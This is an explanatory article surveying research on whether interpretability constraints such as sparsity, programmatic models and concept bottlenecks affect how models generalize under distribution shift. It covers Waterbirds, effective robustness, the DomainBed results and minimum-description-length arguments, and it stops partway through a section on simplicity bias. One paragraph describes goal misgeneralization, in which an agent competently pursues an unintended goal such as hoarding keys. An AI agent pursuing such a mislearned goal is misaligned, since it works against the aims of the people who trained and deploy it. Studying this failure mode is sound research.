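# Does forcing a model to be interpretable change how it generalizes out of distribution?

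## What does it mean to force a model to be interpretable, and how is generalization to new kinds of data measured?

An interpretability constraint restricts a machine-learning model, during or after training, so that people can follow how it computes its output. Some constraints keep a neural network sparse, some replace the network with a short program or formula, and others make it compute its output from concepts that have human names. Developers mostly use these constraints so that they can inspect a model. Some researchers also hope that a readable model will perform better than an opaque one on data unlike its training data, but this is much harder to check.

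Data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data, and in distribution when they come from the same one. A distribution shift is the change from the training distribution to the one on which people use the model. For example, a shift occurs when a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a camera trap to another valley.

### One set of photographs, two rules

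In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a small dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. They then trained networks to tell water birds from land birds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same data, 95% of the water birds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. But in the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

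A classifier can get the training labels right by looking at the bird, or by looking at the background and memorizing the exceptions. Only about 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions (56 of them are water birds on land), and a modern network can easily memorize that many. Both rules then fit the training data perfectly. They also score similarly on new images with the same mix of backgrounds, since the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time.

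A model's inductive bias determines whether it relies on the bird or the background in an image. Inductive bias is whatever leads a model to learn one function rather than another when both fit the training data. The architecture, starting weights, optimizer and training objective all contribute to it. It includes simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions or features, which may favour the bird or the background depending on which is simpler.

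Sagawa and colleagues' results show that networks can fit the same training data equally well and still generalize differently. They trained the same kind of network with two objectives. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error on whichever combination of bird and background the network currently handles worst, so it needs to know the background of every training image. Both networks classified every training image correctly, and their average test accuracies were 97.3% with ordinary training and 97.4% with group DRO. On the worst combination, ordinary training scored 60.0% and group DRO 76.9%, a gap that doesn't show in the training accuracy or the average test accuracy.

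A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift. A learned rule that relies on such a cue is a shortcut. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) uses the example of recognizing cars, where the body of the car is a robust cue and the highway behind it is a spurious one.

A shortcut in a classifier shows up as wrong answers, but an agent that chooses actions can also fail by competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish agents that become incompetent in a new environment from those that fail in this second way, which they call goal misgeneralization. For example, an agent trained to open boxes with keys may go on hoarding keys it no longer needs. The paper points out that a better internal model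 of the environment would probably help an incompetent agent, but could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

### The constraints, and three properties that people run together

Sparsity can mean weight sparsity, where most of a network's connection weights are exactly zero, or activation sparsity, where only a few of its internal units are active on any one input. Both are meant to leave a person fewer paths to trace through the network.

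To build a model that is a program or formula, developers define a small language (comparisons, arithmetic, if-then rules) and search for an expression in it that fits the data. When the program chooses actions, researchers call it a programmatic policy.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts human-named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user who sees a wrongly predicted concept can replace it with the true value, and this correction is called an intervention.

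In simplification after training, developers train the network as usual, then prune it by removing weights or units, or fit a small decision tree or formula to its outputs. The simplified version is faithful if it reflects what the original model computes.

Papers on these methods often use "sparse", "simple" and "interpretable" interchangeably, but a model can have any one of these properties without the others. A sparse model has few non-zero parts. A simple model, in the sense theorists usually intend, has a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given coding scheme. An interpretable model is one whose computation a person can follow. A network with only fifty connections left is sparse, but nobody can read it if each unit responds to a mixture of feathers, waves and brightness. A cryptographic hash function is simple enough to fit on a page of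 code, yet no one can tell which inputs will give an output that starts with a zero without trying them. A field guide's identification key may have thousands of entries, so it is far from simple, but an amateur birdwatcher can still follow it from the first question to the name of the species.

The rule "blue at the bottom of the picture means water bird" is sparse, simple and interpretable, but it is also the shortcut that the Waterbirds dataset was designed to detect.

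### Four routes from a constraint to behaviour on new data

An interpretability constraint could change how a model behaves under distribution shift by excluding functions, excluding inputs, limiting optimization, or letting people correct the model. Experiments often combine these mechanisms, and researchers then credit the model's readable form for an effect that an accompanying change caused.

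Forcing a model to be interpretable can change how it generalizes most directly by excluding functions it could otherwise learn. For example, if every concept in a bird classifier's bottleneck describes the bird's body, the model in principle cannot express a rule about water. Whether this helps depends on which functions the constraint excludes, because it may exclude the intended rule and still allow the shortcut.

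A theorem by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, gives a rough idea of what is at stake. They consider a linear classifier whose input has some features that determine the label and others, the nuisance features, that are irrelevant to it. The shift moves only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier gives non-zero weight to m of them, with every such weight between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against these weights, let σ measure the spread of the shift in each feature, and let C be the highest score that any positively classified point receives. If C is at most τγm, the shift flips a correctly classified positive point with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

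Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

Other things equal, Γ grows with m, so a classifier that relies on many irrelevant features is almost certain to fail. A sparsity constraint that sets nuisance weights to zero lowers m, but a generic sparsity penalty doesn't distinguish nuisance features from useful ones and may remove useful ones instead. Even when m is small enough that the bound no longer guarantees failure, the classifier may still fail.

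Excluding inputs is different from forcing a model to be interpretable, though the two look similar. A program typically reads a few hand-picked numbers, while the neural network it is compared with gets raw pixels. If the spurious cue is not among those numbers, the program cannot use it as a shortcut, but an opaque network would gain just as much from the same restriction. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) similarly describes data augmentation, the routine distortion of training images, as a way of removing features. Random recolouring teaches a model to ignore colour, whether or not anyone can read the model, and should raise accuracy under shift if colour was the spurious cue.

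Constrained models are also often harder to train, so they fit the training data less closely, which can raise or lower OOD accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights until their networks no longer fitted every training image. Worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training but rose from 76.9% to 84.6% with group DRO. When a network cannot fit every example, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong, and if the objective is average loss, those are the examples from rare groups. Sanyal and colleagues found a case where a looser fit is better. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region was a spurious cue and many labels were wrong. Among networks that had fitted every wrong label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy; among those that had not, the two rose together. So a readable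 model that beats an opaque one on noisy data may do so because it fits the training data less closely, which early stopping would have achieved more simply.

Interpretability can help when a person uses it to correct the model. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that had learned to use chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert them only after diagnosis. A radiologist who sees "chest tube" among an interpretable model's concepts can correct the model if they recognize the cue as spurious and have a way to remove it. Without that correction, the interpretable model would miss the same untreated patients as an opaque one. A fair comparison would also give people the same number of hours to debug the opaque model.

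### Measuring an effect

Accuracy on the shifted data is a misleading measure of how well a model generalizes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy dropped 14 points, compared with five for the first. Its lead after the shift may come entirely from its higher accuracy before the shift.

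Their remedy starts from a regularity. Across 78 image classifiers trained without any special robustness measure, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on a newly collected test set almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β to these models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy one should expect from a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

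ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has ρ near zero, however accurate it is. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same tight relation for satellite and wildlife images, though a weaker one for tissue slides from different hospitals. *CNS-Bench* (2025) illustrates what the correction is good for. Larger networks lost less accuracy under the shifts in that benchmark, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the advantage, and their size added nothing.

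Effective robustness can mislead when applied to interpretability constraints, because these constraints often reduce accuracy. Suppose an opaque model scores 95% in distribution and 80% after the shift, while a constrained version scores 90% and 79%. If the curve predicts 74% after the shift for a model that scores 90% in distribution, the constrained version has five points of effective robustness even though it is less accurate on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the intervention minus the shifted accuracy without it. The two measures can have opposite signs. On one test built from video frames, networks hardened against adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, yet hardened versions of one standard network scored on average 8.5 points lower than the plain version. A constraint is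 worth having for its OOD behaviour only if both measures are positive.

The curve also assumes that all the models were trained on the same data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) re-evaluated CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs from the web and had seemed exceptionally robust. CLIP's advantage over standard classifiers disappeared when the evaluation predicted OOD accuracy from several in-distribution tests instead of one. Concept bottlenecks raise the same concern because they are usually trained on concept labels that the opaque baseline doesn't get.

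Sometimes there is no usable curve for predicting OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues found real datasets on which better in-distribution accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which varies how labels are distributed across data sources, found that in-distribution worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. In such cases, it makes sense to compare models with equal in-distribution accuracy directly and to report worst-group accuracy as well as the average.

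In the bird example, a fair test would give both models the same pixels. If the concept model learns from labels for beak shape, the opaque network should get those labels too, as an extra prediction task. Both should get the same number of tries at finding good settings, and the experimenters should choose those settings without looking at shifted data. This last rule is easy to break by accident. The Waterbirds validation set has the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set, so anyone who tunes on it is using shifted data.

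### The DomainBed warning

Unequal tuning can make a new training method look better than it is, as researchers in domain generalization learned in 2020. Their field trains models on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tests them on an unseen one, such as sketches. A decade of work had produced many specialized algorithms for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), in a common test bed, DomainBed. They gave every algorithm, including ERM, 20 random settings for each test domain on seven datasets, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains and the best specialized method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM by more than one point under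 any of the three ways of choosing settings.

ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, all of which were available to other researchers.

In Colored MNIST, one of their datasets, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), designed for such cases, tied with ERM at 52% accuracy when both were tuned on data from the training domains. When both were tuned on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Tuning IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would therefore have given IRM a misleading 18-point gain.

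The finding still held in 2026, with qualifications. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for models that combine video, sound and other signals. After training 7,402 networks, it concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM, but its tables show larger gains on some tasks. The best method beat ERM by eight points at diagnosing motor faults and by five on kitchen videos with all three signals, though by less than one point on sentiment analysis. The ranking also changed from test to test. The method that led on kitchen videos with picture and sound did worse than ERM on motor faults, so nobody could have known in advance which method to pick.

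The choice of pretrained network often affects out-of-distribution accuracy as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM averages 59.8% over four DomainBed datasets and the newer method SAGM averages 61.9% with the same pretrained network, but ERM also reaches 61.9% when it starts from a different one. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that with strong pretrained networks, the leads of several top methods over a simple baseline almost disappear or turn negative, although its own method stays ahead. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) claims average gains of two to four points with the pretrained network frozen. It reports results for training the whole network on only one split, where its method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%, but that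 split was so easy that it left little room for improvement.

Published margins of this size do not always hold up when the experiment is rerun. CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across domains, led ERM by 2.2 points on the Office-Home images in an earlier benchmark. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods, the lead was 0.2 points, and on wildlife photographs CORAL went from 1.5 points ahead to more than seven behind. There is the same reason to doubt a two-point advantage for a concept bottleneck or a sparse network.

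Large-scale pretraining adds a complication, because a model may already have seen the "unseen" domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and other renditions in a web-scale dataset of the kind used to train CLIP. CLIP's accuracy on renditions dropped markedly when it was trained only on natural photographs. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) sorted the DomainBed images by how well a CLIP model matched them to their labels before further training. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method tested struggled on the rest.

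Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to using DomainBed as evidence against specialized methods. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that ERM does so well because most of the popular test sets never shift the spurious cues that would hurt it. If a cue stays predictive in the test domain, a model that relies on it looks robust. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal reliance on spurious cues, and show that when these hold, the strong correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy disappears.

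Average accuracy over a test set can hide such failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy, the reverse of the usual relation. Across a large collection of chest X-ray models, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. The subset was chosen to show a reversal, but the researchers checked the pattern on models that were not used to choose it. In PACS, the DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the test images. If a constraint stopped a network from relying on shortcuts, the benefit would therefore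 be hard to detect on PACS. It would be easier to detect on Waterbirds, which is designed to break the link between bird and background.

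## When does choosing the simplest rule that fits the data work on new data?

Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, is one reason to expect readable models to do better under distribution shift. A theorem supports this advice for new data from the training distribution, but the advice works for data from a different distribution only under extra assumptions.

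### Why short rules are safe in distribution

The principle of minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning as compression. Suppose you want to send the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. You can send a rule and then any corrections it needs. According to MDL, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this the crude two-part version and explains why practical applications need a refined one, but the theories below use the crude version.

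If the rule has to fit every training label, MDL simply picks the shortest rule that does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate the standard guarantee for this case. Let |f*| be the length of the true rule in bits and n the number of randomly drawn training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest fitting rule is wrong on at most a fraction

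(|f*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of new examples from the same distribution. For a true rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, that is about 0.7%.

The proof is a counting argument. A rule with error rate ε fits all n examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. At most 2ᵏ rules have a description of k bits or fewer, so few short rules could fit the examples by luck.

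This guarantee also covers shortcuts, since they do well on the training distribution. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the intended rule accepts any string made of a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. If the training set contains every string of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two strings can be shorter than a procedure that compares the blocks. MDL then picks the list, which wrongly rejects 000111.

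Longer training strings would solve the problem, because fitting them would require a longer list but not a longer procedure. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that, in general, the simplest fitting function carries over to longer inputs once the training inputs are long enough to rule out every other function of equal or lower complexity. With shorter training inputs, no algorithm can guarantee correct results on longer ones. However, finding the simplest fitting function is computationally intractable in general.

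### When the true rule is the simplest one that fits

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into pictures step by step, to draw circles that varied in background, colour and size. The training data covered four of the eight combinations, yet the model also drew the other four correctly.

They then built a miniature version of this task, in which a small two-layer network learned to copy its input, a point in three-dimensional space. The training data had 100 points around each of four corners of a cube, (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). The network also copied points near the four unseen corners, with mean squared errors between about 0.004 and 0.016.

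For comparison, Ge and colleagues trained networks that copied correctly near the four training corners but gave wrong outputs near the unseen corners. Some sent the unseen corners to random positions, some sent them to the wrong corners, and some flipped their coordinates partly or completely. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the network trained only to copy.

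Simple rules work unusually well on this task. The copying map is the only linear map (allowing for a constant shift) that fits the four training corners, so any preference for nearly linear functions leads to the right answer. The wrong networks also had to learn an extra set of distorted targets, and none of them represented a shortcut simpler than copying. If the correct output at (1,1,1) had been an exception to copying, the same preference would have produced a mistake there.

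The accompanying theory concerns shifts in which the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. Let β stand for the model's parameters, ℓₙ(β) for the average loss on n training examples, and R(β) for a measure of complexity such as the sum of squared weights. The learner chooses

β̂ = the β that minimizes ℓₙ(β) + λR(β),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many parameter settings may fit the training distribution equally well. Ge and colleagues assume that the true setting, β*, has the lowest R among them.

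In the constant-gap regime, every other setting that fits equally well is more complex than β* by at least Δ. The penalty must be strong enough for this gap to outweigh the sampling noise in the training loss, but weak enough not to distort the answer. The theorem sets λΔ to eight times the bound on the noise, which shrinks like √(log n / n), so the penalty fades as data accumulate. Once n is large enough, the excess loss on the shifted data is at most a constant times

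[ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) + B₀² ‖I_T^½ I_S⁻¹ ∇R(β*)‖² / Δ² ] · (log n) / n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and shifted data, which measure how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from β*. B₀ is the scale of the noise, and ∇R(β*) is the gradient of the complexity measure. The first term is large when the shifted data depend on parameters that the training data barely constrain. The second term is the loss added by using a penalty, and it quadruples when the simplicity gap halves. Apart from the logarithm, the excess loss falls like 1/n.

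In the vanishing-gap regime, other solutions can be almost as simple as the true one. Ge and colleagues then require that any solution β₀ of nearly the same complexity also has nearly the same parameters:

‖β₀ − β*‖ ≤ (R(β₀) − R(β*))^τ, with τ ≥ 9.

The rate becomes 1/n^(1 − 2/(3τ)), again ignoring logarithms, which is about 1/n^0.93 for τ = 9 and approaches 1/n as τ grows.

This regime is intended for continuous families of solutions, but such families can't meet its condition. The theorem also requires R to be smooth, so a small step away from β* changes R by at most a constant times the length of the step. The condition requires the step to be no longer than the ninth power of that change, which is far smaller than the change itself when the change is small. These two bounds contradict each other near β*, and a continuous family has solutions arbitrarily close to β*. The constant-gap theorem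 is therefore more useful.

The theorem establishes that a penalty on complexity finds the simplest rule that fits, and how fast, but Ge and colleagues assume that this rule is also the right one. If the simplest fitting rule were a shortcut, then by the same argument the learner would converge on it just as quickly. The theorem also requires R to be convex and smooth. Squared weights meet this requirement, but the number of non-zero weights and the length of a program do not, so the result doesn't directly cover sparse networks or programmatic policies.

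### How the amount of data changes the choice

A shortcut often fits the training data slightly worse than the intended rule, as the background does in Waterbirds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use MDL to work out when that small disadvantage matters. Their idealized learner picks the rule p with the lowest expected value of

total cost = L(p) + N · D(p).

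L(p) is the description length of the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D(p), the excess bits per label, is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode a label using p instead of the true label probabilities. Description length matters most when N is small, which favors short rules, while accuracy on the training distribution matters most when N is large.

Marty and colleagues consider three rules. The spurious rule uses a simple cue, such as the background. The robust rule uses features that determine the label in every environment, such as a bird's shape. The environment-dependent rule identifies the environment an example came from, then uses whatever cues are reliable there. This third rule is the most accurate on the training distribution, but it can fail in a new environment.

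Write L_s, L_r and L_e for the three description lengths and D_s, D_r and D_e for the excess bits. Suppose that each rule in this order is longer than the one before and fits better. The robust rule costs less than the spurious one when L_r + N·D_r < L_s + N·D_s, which means

N > N_min = (L_r − L_s) / (D_s − D_r).

By the same algebra, it costs less than the environment-dependent rule when

N < N_max = (L_e − L_r) / (D_r − D_e).

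The learner therefore picks the robust rule only for dataset sizes between N_min and N_max. Below N_min, it uses the shortcut, and above N_max, more data from the same environments makes the learner less robust. If N_min is larger than N_max, the learner never picks the robust rule.

In Waterbirds, a learner that relies on the background must also record which 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions, which by a rough calculation takes at most about 1,370 bits. The bird rule therefore gives a shorter total description only if the rule itself is no more than about 1,370 bits longer than the background rule. That is about 170 bytes, which is very little for describing water birds in raw pixels but plenty for a learner that can already recognize webbed feet.

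Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a version of Colored MNIST in which a network classifies handwritten digits by whether they are at least 5. The shape of the digit is the robust feature. The colour, red or green, is spurious because its relation to the label reverses between two environments. A watermark in the last column of pixels shows which environment an image comes from. The watermark does not predict the label by itself, but a network that detects it can use the colour to predict the label in both environments.

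The first set-up had no informative watermark, and one environment supplied three quarters of the images, so colour alone predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. The digit always predicted the label correctly but was harder to learn. In the second set-up, the environments were balanced and the experimenters had flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit rule to 85% accuracy. The watermark and colour together predicted the label perfectly, but using them meant memorizing 50 watermark patterns for each environment.

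The networks behaved broadly as predicted. In the first set-up, they shifted from relying on colour to relying on the digit as the training set grew. In the second, they relied on the digit most at intermediate sizes, then shifted to the watermark and colour. Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at each transition. However, the observed transitions were gradual, while the theory predicts sudden ones.

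This result is less surprising given how they measured description length. They trained networks on one feature at a time with growing amounts of data, and added up the excess loss before each network converged. A rule therefore counts as "short" if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so the network would naturally also adopt it early when several features compete. Still, the measurements on isolated features predicted when one feature would displace another. All the tests used a small, fully connected network and artificial images with cleanly separated features.

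### A worked example in four languages

In an invented example, the spurious rule takes 200 bits to describe and has 0.20 excess bits per label. The robust rule takes 1,000 bits and has 0.05, and the environment-dependent rule takes 6,000 bits and has none.

With 1,000 examples, the total description lengths for the spurious, robust and environment-dependent rules are 400, 1,050 and 6,000 bits, so the learner picks the spurious rule. With 10,000 examples they are 2,200, 1,500 and 6,000 bits, and it picks the robust rule. With 200,000 examples they are 40,200, 11,000 and 6,000 bits, and it picks the environment-dependent rule. The choice changes at 800/0.15 ≈ 5,333 examples and again at 5,000/0.05 = 100,000 examples.

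These description lengths depend on the language the rules are written in. Expressing "has webbed feet" takes many bits in a language that can only compare pixels, but only a few in a language with a word for webbed feet. The table shows the effect of changing the language while keeping the data and each rule's accuracy the same.

| Language | Spurious rule | Robust rule | Environment-dependent rule | Robust rule is cheapest |
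|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | 6,000 bits | from about 5,333 to 100,000 examples |
| Names the right concepts | 200 bits | 300 bits | 6,000 bits | from about 667 to 114,000 examples |
| Names the spurious cue | 20 bits | 1,000 bits | 6,000 bits | from about 6,533 to 100,000 examples |
| Names the environment | 200 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits | never |

Giving the model the right concepts as ready-made inputs cuts the data requirement by a factor of eight. Giving it the spurious cue raises the requirement by only 1,200 examples, because the shortcut was already short and the new input shortens it by only a few bits. Giving it the environment, such as the hospital's identity, does the most damage, because a rule that depends on the environment then replaces the shortcut before the robust rule can.

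The language matters even more when the shortcut fits almost as well as the robust rule. If the shortcut had 0.06 excess bits per label instead of 0.20, the robust rule would need 80,000 examples in the original language and 10,000 in the one with the right concepts. If both rules fitted equally well, the learner would always pick whichever was shorter in its language, however much data it had. The theory of Ge and colleagues describes this case, with R as the language.

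How simple a rule is therefore depends on the language used to write it, and an interpretability constraint is partly a choice of language. The constraint helps when the right rule is shorter in that language than the alternatives. A readable language can make generalization worse if it has a short expression for the spurious cue.

The example also leaves out how the model learns what webbed feet look like. The information that shortens the robust rule by 700 bits usually comes from human labels or earlier training. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way, by teaching the model structure that makes complex rules easier to learn later. An opaque network with the same pretraining or the same concept labels could get much of the same reduction.

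### Is there a neutral language?

The choice of vocabulary would matter less if one language were the natural one for measuring simplicity. The best-known candidate for a natural measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This length depends on the programming language, but *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) explains that lengths in LISP and Python differ by at most a fixed constant, whatever the output, because a program in one language can simulate the other.

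For very long descriptions the constant is negligible, but for rules of a few hundred or a thousand bits it may decide the outcome. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that reasonable languages should give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If a change of language alters each length in the worked example by up to 300 bits, the difference between the robust and spurious rules could range from 200 to 1,400 bits, which puts N_min between about 1,333 and 9,333 examples. If unreasonable languages are allowed, there is no useful limit. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence, some machine makes it minimally complex.

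The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946. Suppose "grue" means green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" means the reverse. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Grue" looks more complicated than "green" to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter".

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) translate the puzzle into machine learning in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A classifier may learn to tell cats from dogs, or it may learn to do so only when that pixel is red and to swap the answers otherwise. Both rules fit all the training data, but they give opposite answers for any photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

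They solve this by assuming a given set of distinguished features and preferring rules that use few of them. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove that if the true rule uses at most k of n features, then with enough training data, any rule that fits the data and also uses at most k features will have low error on the shifted data. The number of examples needed grows with k log n. The theorem requires that the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution before and after the shift, but the other features can change arbitrarily.

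This makes precise how a sparse rule can help, but the starting features still have to be right. If the input had a feature for "grue" instead of one for "emerald", the grue rule would be the sparse one. The requirement also applies to the features the learned rule uses, so a sparse shortcut isn't protected when its cue shifts.

Aaronson and colleagues also predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, training on census data from California and testing on data from Texas. They used logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Balanced accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% when the model used about 101 of the 711 input columns, and fell to 77.3% when it used about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californians was nearly the same for both, at 87.5% and 87.6%.

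Most of that gap comes from comparing the sparse model with one that had almost no penalty. A developer who tuned the penalty on Californian data alone would have chosen a model with about 449 columns, which scored 86.2% in Texas, 0.6 points below the peak. The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of fewer columns from the benefit of smaller weights.

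### Do real data favour simple rules anyway?

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) defends a general preference for simplicity. The no-free-lunch theorems state that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling data, every learner does equally well on unseen examples, so no preference is better than any other. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data are not a random draw from all possible labellings, because real datasets compress well and almost all possible labellings are incompressible. They also prove a version of the theorem that connects compression to learning: if the labels are random, then with high probability no model that is small compared with the dataset can predict them much better than chance.

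They also argue that neural networks already favour compressible data, even in fields they weren't designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still predicted the labels well, and a bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

This is a good answer to the claim that learning needs a specially designed preference for every problem, but it does not settle which of two compressible rules is right. In the worked example, random yes-or-no labels for 100,000 examples would take about 100,000 bits. The spurious rule needs 20,200 bits in total, and the other two need 6,000 each. All three are simple by that standard, so knowing that real labels are compressible gives little reason to prefer one. Goldblum and colleagues define complexity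 relative to a fixed language and distinguish problems on which a learner generalizes poorly from failures on out-of-distribution examples. Their argument is compatible with the choice of language mattering under distribution shift.

They advise developers to use flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity and to avoid hard restrictions, which seems to count against interpretability constraints. Yang and colleagues agree for data from the training distribution, where a broader language does little harm as long as it can still express the right rule almost as briefly. But they show that the extra freedom can do harm under distribution shift.

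Yang and colleagues study a language model that solves a problem by breaking it into subproblems. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model's input includes everything written so far. In their recursive version, the input is only the current subproblem, and the model passes back only the answer. Suppose the model with the full input finds a rule that fits the data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the subproblem. They prove that this shorter rule must rely on the surrounding text, and that it will get at least one familiar subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the same rule would fit the data using only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer.

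The researchers trained small recursive and chain-of-thought transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions. Both were at least 99.6% accurate within the range of training lengths. When the written-out computation was 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum training length, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. In six further tests, the researchers planted a cue in the surrounding text that matched the answer only during training. Once the cue stopped matching, the recursive model scored between 86% and 99.7%, while the chain-of-thought model scored at most 14.7%. Between 70% and 99% of its answers were the ones the cue predicted.

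So a hard restriction can remove a shortcut that a soft preference for simplicity would select. But this restriction works by excluding inputs, and the recursive model is as opaque as the other model. People must also know in advance which text is irrelevant to each subproblem. That is easy in arithmetic, but with a chest X-ray or a photograph of a bird, perhaps nobody knows which parts of the image are irrelevant.

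## Does the preference of neural networks for simple features help or hurt under shift?

Ordinary neural networks prefer simple features even though they aren't interpretable. Experiments on them therefore show the effect of simplicity without the human labels, hand-picked inputs and corrections that often come with an interpretable model.

### One straight cut or several

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some features are harder to use. In one dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so one cut separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The researchers define a feature's simplicity by the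 fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it.

They then tested which features the trained networks used. To randomize a feature, they gave each example a value drawn from the feature's overall distribution, which breaks the link to the label. Randomizing the one simple feature reduced the networks' AUC (where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) to 0.5. Randomizing all 49 complex features at once left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the networks' output scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

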